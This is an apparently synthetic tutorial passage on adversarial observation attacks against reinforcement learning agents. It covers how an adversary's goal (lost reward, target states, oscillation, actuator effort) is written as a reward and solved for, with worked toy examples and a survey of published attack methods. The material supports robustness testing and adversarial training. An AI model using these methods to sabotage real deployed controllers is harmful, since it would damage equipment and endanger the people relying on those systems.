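# Adversary objectives in attacks on reinforcement learning agents: lost reward, target states, oscillation and control effort

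## What the adversary can change and what it may want

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to choose actions by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. Researchers have applied it to games, robotics, autonomous driving and energy management. A trained agent acts on what it observes, so an adversary who can alter the observations can change the agent's behaviour without modifying the agent itself. The adversary may want the agent to earn little reward, or it may want the system to reach a particular state, swing back and forth, or waste energy. These goals call for different attacks, and an agent that withstands one attack may fail against another.

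### Agents, rewards and values

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities or picks the action directly, and its input can range from four numbers to a stack of video frames.

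For example, Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for a software library of test environments, describes a task in which the agent balances a pole hinged to a cart on a frictionless track. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and receives a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. In the newer version of the task, it ends after 500 steps if neither happens.

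The value of a state under a policy is the reward the agent can expect to collect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Here E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a full cart-pole run of 500 steps has a value of about 99. A run that ends after 300 steps collects 40% less undiscounted reward, but its value is still about 95. Readers therefore need to know whether a reported figure for an attack's damage is discounted.

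The Q-value applies the same idea to a single choice. It is the value of taking action a now and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), summed over next states s′

When the pole leans right, a push to the right brings the cart back under it, so that push should have the higher Q-value.

### The loop under attack

In ordinary operation, as Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* sets out, the agent observes the situation and acts, and the environment responds with a new situation and a reward. An observation attack adds one step to this loop. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, formalise it as follows:

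1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary reads s and selects a perturbed observation s̄.
3. The agent receives s̄ and draws an action a from π(· | s̄).
4. The environment moves on from s, with probabilities P(· | s, a).

Suppose the pole leans 1° to the right and the adversary shows the agent a lean of 1° to the left. The agent pushes the cart left, out from under the pole, and the true lean grows. At the next step the adversary has a larger lean to hide. The attack leaves the physics unchanged, and the agent acts as it was trained to act in the state it was shown.

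The adversary picks s̄ using the attack policy χ, so that s̄ = χ(s). The agent then acts on the environment as though it followed a different policy, the perturbed policy π∘χ. In their later conference slides, *Optimal attacks on Reinforcement Learning policies*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) compare the adversary to a "man in the middle", the computer-security term for someone who intercepts and alters what passes between two parties.

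*Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, a conference tutorial by Radanović, Singla and colleagues (2022), also covers adversaries who physically alter the environment's state or tamper with the agent's actions. In poisoning, the adversary interferes with training and so shapes the policy itself, whereas an observation attack targets a finished policy with fixed weights.

A test is uninformative if the adversary can show the agent anything, so testers usually set a budget ε, the largest distance allowed between s and s̄. The budget also keeps the attack hard to notice. The meaning of ε depends on how the tester measures distance. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested attacks on agents playing four Atari games, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which caps the change to each pixel, ε = 0.001 often cut the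 agent's score by half or more. A change that small disappears when the image is rounded to ordinary 8-bit values, so only an adversary with access to the network's unrounded input could make it.

The experiments also limited the adversary with the ℓ₁ norm, which caps the total change across all pixels. The agent's input was four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so the ℓ₁ budget matching ε = 0.001 is about 28 units of brightness, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In Pong, an adversary under this kind of limit drew a fake ball below the real one.

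Physical states also make it harder to choose ε, because their components have different units. On the cart-pole, an error of 0.05 radians in the pole's angle is almost 3°, about a quarter of the way to the point where the episode ends. An error of 0.05 in the cart's position is only 2% of the way to the edge. Unless the tester rescales the components first, a single ε allows a serious error in the angle but only a trivial one in the position.

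**What the adversary knows.** In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the agent's policy and the environment's dynamics and rewards, and can use them to compute its attack. "Black-box" covers more than one kind of access, so readers of a test report can't tell from that term alone which kind the adversary had. Russo and Proutiere's black-box adversary observes how the true state changes and its own reward, and learns to attack by practising on the target. The black-box adversary of Huang and colleagues trains its own agent on the same game, computes perturbations against that agent and applies them to the target. Huang and colleagues found that attacks weakened as the adversary knew less, though in most games even perturbations computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm still did significant damage.

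### Terms from feedback control

Two of the adversary's possible goals, oscillation and control effort, come from control engineering, where the agent is called a controller. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, define feedback as a connection in which two dynamical systems influence each other. Their early engineering example is the centrifugal governor of a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, spinning balls spread apart and a linkage closes the throttle; when it slows down, the balls fall back and the throttle opens. Such a loop can hold a speed steady under changing loads, but badly applied feedback can cause oscillations or runaway behaviour in a system that had neither. An adversary who falsifies the measurement in a feedback loop can try to cause this deliberately.

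An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in if it starts there. According to Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, a page accompanying the same textbook, an equilibrium is stable if a system that starts near it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it over time. Without an agent, the upright pole is an unstable equilibrium because the slightest lean grows. A good policy makes the upright position stable. A system can also settle into a limit cycle, a motion that repeats with a fixed period, such as a cart rolling from side to side forever while the pole stays up.

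Every real actuator (the motor, valve or heater that carries out the action) has a limit. *Stability and Stabilization of Linear Systems with Saturating Actuators* (Tarbouriech, Garcia and colleagues, 2011) describes such limits as present in practically all control systems, usually for physical or safety reasons. Control authority is the corrective action still available before the actuator reaches its limit. A motor already at full power has no control authority left in that direction, whatever the agent requests.

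Engineers often score a controller with a quadratic cost. For a system with one state variable x, measured as the deviation from where it should be, and one action a, the cost is the sum over time of

q x² + ρ a²

where the weights q and ρ set how much deviation matters against effort. Squaring makes one large deviation more expensive than several small ones that add up to the same amount. The part with a² is the control effort. On the standard cart-pole it tells a tester nothing, since every push has the same strength, so a test of control effort needs a system on which the agent can vary its force.

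### From gradient heuristics to explicit goals

The only stated goal of the early attacks was to make the agent's next action worse. Huang and colleagues borrowed their method from image classification, where small changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it. They treated the agent's preferred action as the correct label and moved the input one step in the direction that most reduced the network's confidence in that label. This technique, called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient computation per frame.

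If an attack only lowers the probability of the best action, the agent may switch to one that is almost as good. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) makes this objection and defines an attack as a perturbation that raises the probability of the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value in the true state. The simplest version tries random perturbations and keeps the one that makes the agent take the action with the lowest Q-value. A stronger version follows a gradient towards the worst action. Both assume that the agent's Q-values are close to correct.

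The timing of perturbations also matters. Radanović and colleagues describe an attack by Lin and colleagues (2017) that perturbs the observation only when the agent strongly prefers one action over another. On Pong, it drove the score to its minimum by perturbing 15% of the time steps, whereas the uniform attack needed to perturb all of them to do the same.

Russo and Proutiere traced the common weakness of these methods to what they optimise. The gradient attacks work from the agent's unperturbed policy or its Q-values, and a Q-value assumes that the agent acts normally from the next step onwards, which is not true under a continuing attack. An adversary that keeps attacking may do more damage overall by inducing an action that looks harmless now but leads to a state where later deceptions are more harmful. On a small grid, where the agent loses a point for every step it takes to reach a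 corner, the worst-action attack did less harm than an attack planned over the whole path.

Planning over a whole path requires the adversary to state what it is planning for. In their formulation the adversary collects its own reward at each step, normally a function g(s, a) of the true state and the agent's action, and finding the best attack becomes an MDP in its own right. They list four things an adversary might want:

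| Goal | What the adversary collects at each step | What it could look like on a balancing pole |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reward | −r(s, a), the negated reward | The pole falls as early as possible |
| Specific states | No formula given | The pole stays up, but the cart sits near one end of the track |
| Oscillation in the system's output | No formula given | The cart rolls from side to side |
| Reduced controllability | An amount proportional to a², the energy the agent spends | The agent pushes much harder than balancing requires (with variable force) |

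Russo and Proutiere call lost reward the most natural goal and use it in all their experiments, but they give the other three objectives only a sentence or two. The last objective is also open to question as worded. In control theory, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can move it from any state to any other. This is a property of the system and its actuators, so false observations don't change it. A reward of a² favors high control effort, and whether that reduces anything an engineer would call controllability needs a separate argument.

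An earlier attack had used the squared action in a different role. Pattanaik and colleagues report that Mandlekar and colleagues (2017) built an attack that minimised the squared size of the control input, and they criticise this as a heuristic with no guarantee of being the best attack. The criticism is fair if the adversary wants to reduce the agent's reward. But if the adversary wants the agent to waste energy, maximising the squared input is the goal itself. Testers therefore have to state the adversary's goal before anyone can judge how strong their attack was.

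### Who sets such goals, and why

Most people who specify an adversary's goal are trying to make agents more reliable, for example by testing their robustness. Russo and Proutiere consider optimal attacks crucial for these tests, since an agent should ideally resist every attack of reasonable size, and surviving a weak attack is poor evidence that it can.

The other use is adversarial training, in which the agent learns while an adversary interferes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys these methods as a way of preparing agents for the gap between simulation and the real world. Pattanaik and colleagues had a similar purpose, and their adversarially trained agents coped better with changes in physical parameters such as mass and friction, on the cart-pole and on simulated walking robots. This is robustness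 to a changed environment, not to a further attack. The adversary's goal also shapes the agent, because it determines which failures the agent practises against. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly writes the adversary's objective as a separate term in its general formula for adversarial training.

In practice, the most common goal is to reduce the agent's reward. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the observation attack as an attempt to minimise the agent's long-term reward. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025), which deals with hostile agents sharing the environment, finds that existing designs typically use the negative of the victim's reward. A tester who uses a published attack is therefore likely to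 be testing for lost reward, even where the failure that matters for the system is a worn-out actuator or an oscillation that hardly affects the agent's reward.

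## Writing the goal as a reward and solving for the attack

Russo and Proutiere model the adversary's problem as a Markov decision process, the attack MDP, in which the agent is part of the environment and the adversary's goal is written as a reward. Standard algorithms can then search for the best attack. In small systems, they can also show that no adversary with the given budget can achieve a particular goal.

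### The agent as part of the environment

A line of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, is small enough to solve by hand. At each step the agent moves one cell left (a = −1), stays (a = 0) or moves one cell right (a = +1). Its policy is to step towards cell 2 and stay there. Its reward is r = −|s − 2|, so at each step it loses one point for each cell of distance from cell 2. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent starts in cell 2, so without an adversary it never moves and loses nothing. The adversary can shift the observation by at most one cell, and the observation must still be a cell from 0 to 4.

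The states of the attack MDP are the true states s, here the five cells. In each state, the adversary's action is to choose any perturbed observation s̄ within distance ε of s. When the agent is in cell 3, the adversary can show it cell 2, 3 or 4, but when the agent is in cell 4, it can show only cell 3 or 4.

Averaging over the actions that the agent may take on seeing s̄ gives the transition probabilities:

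P̄(s′ | s, s̄) = Σₐ π(a | s̄) P(s′ | s, a)

The adversary reward g(s, a) depends on an action that the adversary can influence but not pick. The same average turns it into an expected reward for showing s̄ in state s:

ḡ(s, s̄) = Σₐ π(a | s̄) g(s, a)

Suppose instead that the agent, on seeing cell 1, steps right 90% of the time and otherwise stays. An adversary that shows cell 1 while the agent is in cell 2 moves it to cell 3 with probability 0.9. If the adversary's reward is a², its expected reward for this step is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The agent in the example always takes the same action when it sees the same cell, so each such sum has a single non-zero term.

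The best attack policy χ maximises the expected discounted sum of the adversary's reward g. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) arrived at the same construction and called the setting a state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP. That paper and *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) both set g to the negative of the agent's reward. The formula for P̄ contains no reward, so a tester who changes the goal only has to replace g. *RAT* (2024) states the equivalence for an adversary whose reward comes from human preferences about how the agent should behave.

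Russo and Proutiere enforce the budget by leaving disallowed observations out of the adversary's action set. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead keeps every state as a possible action and attaches a large negative reward to those outside the limit. The penalty must outweigh anything the adversary could gain later from one forbidden observation, or the computed attack will break the budget.

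The construction also requires the agent's policy to stay fixed. If the agent kept learning, or changed its behaviour when it detected an attack, P̄ would change during the attack, and the agent and adversary would be playing a game. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) treats the problem as such a game and notes that most earlier work assumes policies that depend only on the current state or observation.

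### Why the reward uses the true state, and what the adversary must see

The function g depends on the true state s because the adversary wants to affect the environment, which evolves from s. For example, a pole falls when its true angle passes 12°, whatever angle the agent saw. If g depended on s̄ instead, the adversary could "reach" a target state just by showing it to the agent. Similarly, g uses the action the agent actually takes, since that action moves the system and uses energy.

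The adversary has to see s at every step, because it picks s̄ from the neighbourhood of s. The goal determines what else it needs. Russo and Proutiere note that an adversary with target states may need to observe only the states, while one that wants to reduce the agent's reward also needs the reward at each step. For control effort, it needs the agent's actions. To make the agent follow a target policy π†, it needs the actions and its own copy of π†.

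*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that an attacker can typically observe states, actions and rewards, and calls this easy to satisfy in the real world. The assumption holds in a simulator, where the software returns a reward at every step, but it is less convincing for a deployed controller, which may produce no reward signal because its designers needed the reward only for training. An adversary that wants to reduce the reward must then know or estimate the formula for r, while one that wants to push the system into a particular state needs no information about the agent's reward. Lost reward, the usual goal in published tests, can therefore require more knowledge than the alternatives.

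### Value iteration on the five cells

An adversary that knows the policy, the dynamics and its own reward can compute the best attack by value iteration. It starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly applies

V(s) ← max over allowed s̄ of [ ḡ(s, s̄) + γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, s̄) V(s′) ]

until the values stop changing. The best attack shows, in each state, the s̄ that achieves the maximum. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues prove for lost reward that this converges to the right answer, because every sweep over the states shrinks the largest remaining error by at least the factor γ. The argument is the standard one for MDPs and holds for any bounded g.

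The adversary can change the agent's action only in the middle three of the five cells. In cells 0 and 4, every allowed observation makes the agent step inward. In cells 1 and 3, the adversary can make the agent step inward by showing the true cell or stay by showing cell 2. In cell 2, it can make the agent take any of the three actions.

For lost reward, g = |s − 2|. The first sweep gives the five cells the values 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. In the second sweep, showing cell 2 to an agent in cell 3 keeps it there and is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, while showing the true cell sends it back to cell 2 and is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The adversary therefore prefers to show cell 2, in this sweep and every later one. After 50 sweeps the value of cell 2 is 8.95, and in the limit the five values are 11, 10, 9, 10 and 11.

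In the resulting attack, the adversary shows cell 1 at the start, and the agent steps right, into cell 3. From then on the adversary shows cell 2, and the agent stays in cell 3, as it would at its goal. The agent loses nothing at the first step and one point at every later step, so its return is −(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −9. It moves only once, so its discounted effort is 1.

If the adversary collects a² instead, parking the agent is a poor choice. The adversary again shows cell 1 at the start to send the agent to cell 3. There it shows the agent's true position, and the agent steps back to cell 2. The agent shuttles between the two cells forever, using one unit of effort at every step, which gives the adversary a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. No attack could score more, since a² is never above 1. The agent is away from cell 2 only half the time, and its return is −(0.9 + 0.729 + …) = −0.9/(1 − 0.81),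 or about −4.74.

| Goal | Adversary collects | Agent's path from cell 2 | Adversary's value | Agent's return | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reward | Distance from cell 2 | Steps to cell 3 and stays | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Control effort | a² | Shuttles between cells 2 and 3 | 10 | −4.74 | 10 |
| Target cell 1 | 1 in cell 1, otherwise 0 | Steps to cell 1 and stays | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Target cell 4 | 1 in cell 4, otherwise 0 | Never reaches cell 4 | 0 | Depends on tie-breaking | Depends on tie-breaking |

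To drive the agent to cell 1, the adversary shows it cell 3 at the start and cell 2 afterwards. Because the line is symmetric, the agent loses exactly as much reward as it would if the adversary kept it in cell 3. Value iteration for lost reward could therefore have returned either attack, depending on how the program breaks ties. A tester who saw this one might conclude that lost-reward attacks also test for cell 1, when the program only happened to break the tie that way.

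With this budget, the adversary can't get the agent to cell 4. The agent steps right from cell 3 only if it sees cell 0 or 1, and the adversary can't show it either one there. Every attack therefore has a value of 0, and value iteration gives no basis for choosing among them. With ε = 2, the adversary can show the agent cell 1 when it is in cell 3 and then cell 2 when it is in cell 4, which gives the attack a value of 8.1.

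In the same example, rewarding the adversary for the wrong state produces a weaker attack. Suppose a tester wants the agent to lose reward but computes the distance from the observation, so that the adversary collects |s̄ − 2|. The adversary's best attack is then to show the agent cell 1 when it is in cell 2 and cell 4 when it is in cell 3. The agent moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3, and the adversary scores about 14.74, well above the 9 that the correct reward allows. But the agent's return is only −4.74, about half the loss that the budget permits. This error is easy to make in software that perturbs the observation before calculating the adversary's reward.

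### Learning the attack when the model is unknown or the state is large

Value iteration needs both the policy and the dynamics, and some adversaries called white-box don't have both. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, use the term for an adversary that knows π but has to learn how the environment behaves. An adversary missing part of the model can use reinforcement learning to find by trial and error which observations bring in more g. Zhang and colleagues (2021) stress that this requires no gradients from the agent's network, since the adversary only needs to run the agent and watch.

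The main difficulty is the number of choices. In an ordinary task the state may be large, but the agent picks from a handful of actions. In the attack MDP, the adversary's actions are the states near the true one. In the five-cell example, that gives it at most three options. If the state is a single frame of 84 by 84 pixels, and the adversary may only leave each pixel alone or move it one brightness level up or down, it has 3⁷⁰⁵⁶ options. That number has 3,367 digits, so the adversary can't compare all the options in even one state.

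This means Russo and Proutiere can't use a deep Q-network (DQN) on raw images, because a DQN has one output for every possible action. They mostly use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), whose network outputs one action directly. A final layer shrinks any perturbation larger than ε to that limit and adds the result to the true state. They originally also rejected methods that keep a probability distribution over actions, because they considered the action space too big for one. However, their 2021 slides list one such method, proximal policy optimisation, as an option alongside DDPG.

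Another approach is to limit the perturbations the adversary can choose from. For Pong, Russo and Proutiere describe the frame by four numbers, two for the ball's position and one for each paddle, and let the adversary change one of them by one pixel. This gives eight possible changes, few enough for DQN. The adversary then has to turn the altered numbers back into a convincing image, which Russo and Proutiere call non-trivial in their slides. It also can't use perturbations that don't correspond to moving an object, so the damage it achieves is a lower bound on the damage possible with the full budget.

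The form of g(s, a) allows a more general simplification. Once the agent has chosen its action, the observation that prompted it has no further effect on the environment or on the adversary's reward. Russo and Proutiere use this for lost reward. If the adversary can see the agent's actions, it can learn the value to itself of each action instead of each possible observation. The same algebra works for any g(s, a). In the five-cell example, the 108 possible attack policies produce only 12 different behaviours in the agent.

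Sun and colleagues base their attack method, PA-AD, on this idea. One component, the director, learns by reinforcement learning in which direction to push the agent's action probabilities in each state. The other, the actor, searches for the allowed observation that pushes them furthest in that direction. In an Atari game with 18 actions, the director chooses a vector of 18 numbers, whereas an ordinary learned adversary would have to choose an image, but the actor has to know the agent's policy. Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always pushes as far as the budget allows in some direction, so choosing only the direction doesn't rule out an optimal attack. They state the theorem for lost reward, but they treat the reward as an arbitrary function of true state and action, so the theorem should also hold for target states or control effort. It would not cover a goal that also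 penalizes the perturbation itself.

Value iteration is guaranteed to find an optimal attack on five cells, but training a neural network is not. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing their learned attack. A low score may mean that the goal is out of reach or that the search failed, and the search is more likely to fail for some goals than for others. An adversary that collects a² gets feedback at every step, while one that collects 1 in a distant target state and 0 elsewhere learns nothing until it first reaches that state by chance.

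### Interference at four points in a step

So far the adversary alters only observations. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the attack MDP to an adversary that can interfere at four points within each time step, which they call subtimes:

1. The environment enters a state s, which the adversary may replace.
2. The environment produces an observation o, and the adversary may alter it before the agent sees it.
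3. The agent chooses an action a, and the adversary may alter it before it takes effect.
4. The environment produces a reward r, and the adversary may alter it before the agent receives it.

The adversary makes a separate decision at each subtime, choosing from that subtime's own set of allowed changes. Its choice can depend on what has already happened in the step, so the states of the larger process, the meta-MDP, are partial records of a step: s, then (s, o), then (s, o, a), then (s, o, a, r). At the end of the step, the adversary can discard the record and start again from the next state. To test only observation attacks, a tester restricts the other three sets to "no change".

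The adversary collects its reward, now written g(s, a, r), once every four subtimes. Discounting by γ at every subtime would shrink future rewards far too much, so McMahan and colleagues use γ^(1/4) instead. For γ = 0.9 this is about 0.974, which gives a discount of 0.9 over four subtimes. If the count of subtimes starts at zero, the reward falls on the last of each group of four, so every value is multiplied by γ^(3/4), about 0.92. This doesn't change which attack is best, but it means the values can't be compared directly with those from the simpler attack MDP.

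Adding r to the adversary's reward makes little difference when the adversary can't alter rewards. The probability of each r then depends only on s and a, so averaging over r turns g(s, a, r) back into a function of s and a. When the adversary can alter rewards, the lost-reward goal g = −r counts the altered reward, so the adversary can score well just by sending the agent a low number. That number doesn't change the behaviour of a trained agent with fixed weights, because the agent no longer learns from its reward. Tests of such an agent for lost reward should therefore leave out reward attacks.

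McMahan and colleagues prove that the best value in the meta-MDP is the most that any attack on the fixed policy can achieve, and that the adversary can reach it with a deterministic rule that uses only information from the current step. They also show that if the environment's rewards take finitely many values or the adversary can't alter them, the adversary can compute such an attack in polynomial time or learn one from a polynomial number of interactions. Since g is arbitrary, these results apply to every goal that can be written as g(s, a, r), not just lost reward.

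"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the environment's full description, which includes a list of all its states. When the states are images, that list is astronomically long, so the theorem is consistent with the difficulties described above. Another result covers some environments with very many states, if both the environment and the agent's policy are linear (their probabilities are inner products of feature vectors). The meta-MDP is then linear too, with at most one extra dimension. The simpler attack MDP loses the linear form because P̄ multiplies π by P, whereas the meta-MDP keeps π and P separate by splitting each step into subtimes. Neural-network policies generally aren't linear in this sense.

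McMahan and colleagues compare three of the four kinds of interference in an experiment where the adversary's goal is always lost reward. An agent crosses a 10 by 10 grid in 20 steps, earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 whenever it enters lava. Without an attack it scores 3. The adversary can act only in two corner regions of the grid, but it can make any change there. Altering observations lowers the score to −100, and altering actions lowers it to −160. Moving the agent directly to another cell does less harm, lowering the score only to 0, which they explain by the fact that an agent placed in lava leaves at once.

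### Goals that depend on the past

Some goals concern a sequence of events, and a reward based only on the current state and action can't express them. Suppose the adversary wants the agent's actions to change as sharply as possible and receives a reward of (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² at time t. In cell 2, a step right earns 0, 1 or 4, depending on whether the previous action was a step right, a stay or a step left. A function of only the cell and the current action can't produce all three values.

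The remedy is to add the missing information to the state. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for the opposite purpose, to train agents that act smoothly on simulated robots and in building energy management. It subtracts a multiple of the squared change in action from the agent's reward. Its other penalties apply to changes in the rate of change, and the highest-order one needs the last three actions, so the state includes all three. An adversary can use the same enlarged state and reverse the sign of the penalty.

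On the five cells, one previous action is enough, and the number of states grows from 5 to 15. From cell 2 after a stay, the best attack makes the agent alternate between right and left. The adversary collects 1 at the first step and 4 at each later one, for a value of 1 + 36 = 37. The best cell to show the agent in cell 2 now depends on how it got there. The adversary should show cell 3 if the agent has just stepped right from cell 1, to send it back, and cell 1 if the agent has just stepped left from cell 3. An attack that always shows cell 1 in cell 2 still scores 37 when the agent starts in cell 2, but only 33.4 when it starts in cell 1, where 37 is also possible.

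*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the general theory for translating a problem whose reward depends on the sequence of states into an equivalent MDP with larger states. A policy that solves the MDP has the same value in the original problem. For example, to reward only the first time an event happens, the state needs one extra bit that records whether it has happened yet. Building the larger MDP by hand can be very difficult, and its size affects how well many algorithms work. Thiébaux and colleagues' software builds it automatically from a description in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences.

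Other goals depend on a total, such as draining a battery, which happens only when the agent's energy use adds up to the battery's charge. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) handles accumulated rewards by including the running total z in the state and updating it at each step as z′ = z + r(s, a). For the battery, the adversary would replace r with the energy used at each step, a². The state then contains a continuous number even if the original system had only a few states.

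| Goal | Adversary reward | Added to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reward | −r(s, a) | Nothing |
| Target states | 1 in a target state, otherwise 0 | Nothing |
| Target policy | 1 if a = π†(s), otherwise 0 | Nothing |
| Control effort | a² | Nothing |
| Abrupt changes in action | (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² | The previous action |
| Reaching a state once | 1 on the first visit only | One bit |
| Total effort above a limit | 1 when the total first passes the limit | The running total |

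Some goals about change need no addition to the state. The cart-pole's state already includes the cart's velocity, so an adversary that wants the cart to move fast can use g(s, a) as it stands. If the state contains only a position, the adversary can still reward the distance between this position and the next one, because averaging over the possible next states leaves a function of s and a. A reversal of direction involves two successive movements, so the adversary has to keep the previous position or action to reward it.

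If the agent also has a memory, the adversary must track it even for a goal as simple as lost reward. McMahan and colleagues extend the meta-MDP to agents with a finite memory by adding its contents to the adversary's state. The Atari agents that Huang and colleagues attacked read four frames at a time. Under a continuing attack, the adversary may already have altered three of those frames, so what it should show next depends on what it showed before. A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of internal numbers, and an adversary that can't read them must attack without knowing the full state of its decision problem.

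## Minimising the agent's cumulative reward

Lost reward is the easiest goal for a tester to state, because the adversary's reward function is just the negative of the agent's existing one, g = −r. Two identities then relate the adversary's values to the agent's, which helps with training an attack. However, the adversary targets every term in r, including those that designers added only to help the agent learn.

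### Two identities

Under an attack policy χ, the same sequence of true states and actions decides what both parties receive. At each step the agent collects r(s, a) and the adversary collects −r(s, a), so their discounted sums are opposites in every run. The averages are therefore opposites too:

V^χ(s) = −V^(π∘χ)(s)

The left side is the value of the attack to the adversary, and V^(π∘χ) is the value of the perturbed policy to the agent.

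The Q-value of a perturbed observation is what the adversary can expect if it shows s̄ once and then goes back to following χ. In the attack MDP this is

Q^χ(s, s̄) = ḡ(s, s̄) + γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, s̄) V^χ(s′)

With g = −r, the first term equals −Σₐ π(a | s̄) r(s, a). Replacing V^χ with −V^(π∘χ) and writing out P̄ gives

Q^χ(s, s̄) = −Σₐ π(a | s̄) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^(π∘χ)(s′) ] = −Σₐ π(a | s̄) Q^(π∘χ)(s, a)

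If the agent always takes the same action on seeing s̄, only one term of the sum is left:

Q^χ(s, s̄) = −Q^(π∘χ)(s, π(s̄))

Russo and Proutiere state both identities correctly, but the first line of their derivation puts an extra minus sign in front of the adversary's expected reward, which already includes one. Code that copied this line would reward the adversary for helping the agent at the current step and harming it at all later steps.

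The five-cell line can be used to check this. Under the lost-reward attack, the adversary's value is 9 in cell 2 and 10 in cell 3. If the adversary shows the agent the true cell once in cell 3 and then resumes the attack, the agent loses one point and steps left to cell 2. That step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 to the adversary. The agent's Q-value for the same step under continuing attack is the negative of this, −1 + 0.9 × (−9) = −9.1.

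An adversary that knows π can use the second identity to derive a gradient for improving its attack. Russo and Proutiere split this gradient into three factors: how the agent's value changes with its action, how the action changes with the observation, and how the observation changes with the parameters of the attack. The adversary only needs to learn the first from experience, since it can compute the other two from the networks.

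### Why the next action is the wrong thing to optimise

The Q-value in these identities, Q^(π∘χ), is the expected return if the attack continues after the current action. Pattanaik and colleagues' worst-action attack instead uses Q^π, the expected return without further attacks, so the two Q-values can rank the agent's actions differently.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. It can go straight home at no cost, walk through a puddle and lose 3 points, or take a ledge and lose 1 point. An agent that acts normally crosses the ledge safely and gets home. But on the ledge, a second false observation within the budget would make it step off and lose 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the losses are as follows:

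| Agent's move at the fork | Loss if the agent then acts normally | Loss if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|
| Straight home | 0 | 0 |
| Puddle | 3 | 3 |
| Ledge | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |

An adversary that ranks moves by Q^π sends the agent through the puddle and gains 3, while one that plans over the whole path sends it to the ledge and gains 10. An attack that only lowers the probability of the agent's preferred move, such as Huang and colleagues', does not favour either detour.

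One-step attacks are sometimes optimal. On the five-cell line, stepping away from cell 2 and staying in cell 3 have the agent's lowest reachable Q^π, so the worst-action attack is also the best attack there. But a tester can't tell from the attack itself whether it is the strongest one. Sun and colleagues sort the existing heuristics into four types and prove that each type can miss the strongest attack on some tasks.

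A more recent surrogate drops Q-values altogether. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, object that many gradient attacks draw one action from the agent's policy and push the agent away from it. In a continuous action space, the agent can then pick a neighbouring action that is almost as good. Their attack, DAPGD, pushes the whole distribution of actions away from the original one. It measures the gap by the Bhattacharyya distance:

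−ln ∫ √( π(a | s̄) π(a | s) ) da

The integral is 1 when the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as their overlap disappears, so the distance starts at 0 and grows without limit. The attack starts from a small random shift because the distance is at its minimum at the true state, where its gradient is zero. It then takes 50 or 100 small gradient steps while staying within the budget.

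Duan and colleagues tested DAPGD on a simulated race car with three tasks: reaching a goal, driving in a circle and pressing buttons. They report that its reduction in reward was, on average, 18.67% larger than that of the best competing attack. Most of this advantage comes from the button task, where the reduction was about 45% larger. On the other two tasks it was only 5% to 7% larger. TPGD, the runner-up in all three tasks, also compares distributions but uses a different measure, KL divergence. On the circle task, where the unattacked car scored 42.1, ordinary projected gradient descent removed at most 1.3 points, TPGD 8.4 and DAPGD 8.8. This suggests that comparing distributions mattered much more than the choice of measure.

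The formula has no reward term, so DAPGD favours any large change in behaviour, whether or not it lowers the agent's reward. At the fork, the puddle and the ledge would score equally, since neither overlaps with going straight home. Duan and colleagues compared DAPGD only with other gradient attacks, so their results don't show how close it comes to an attack that plans ahead.

### The worst case for a fixed policy

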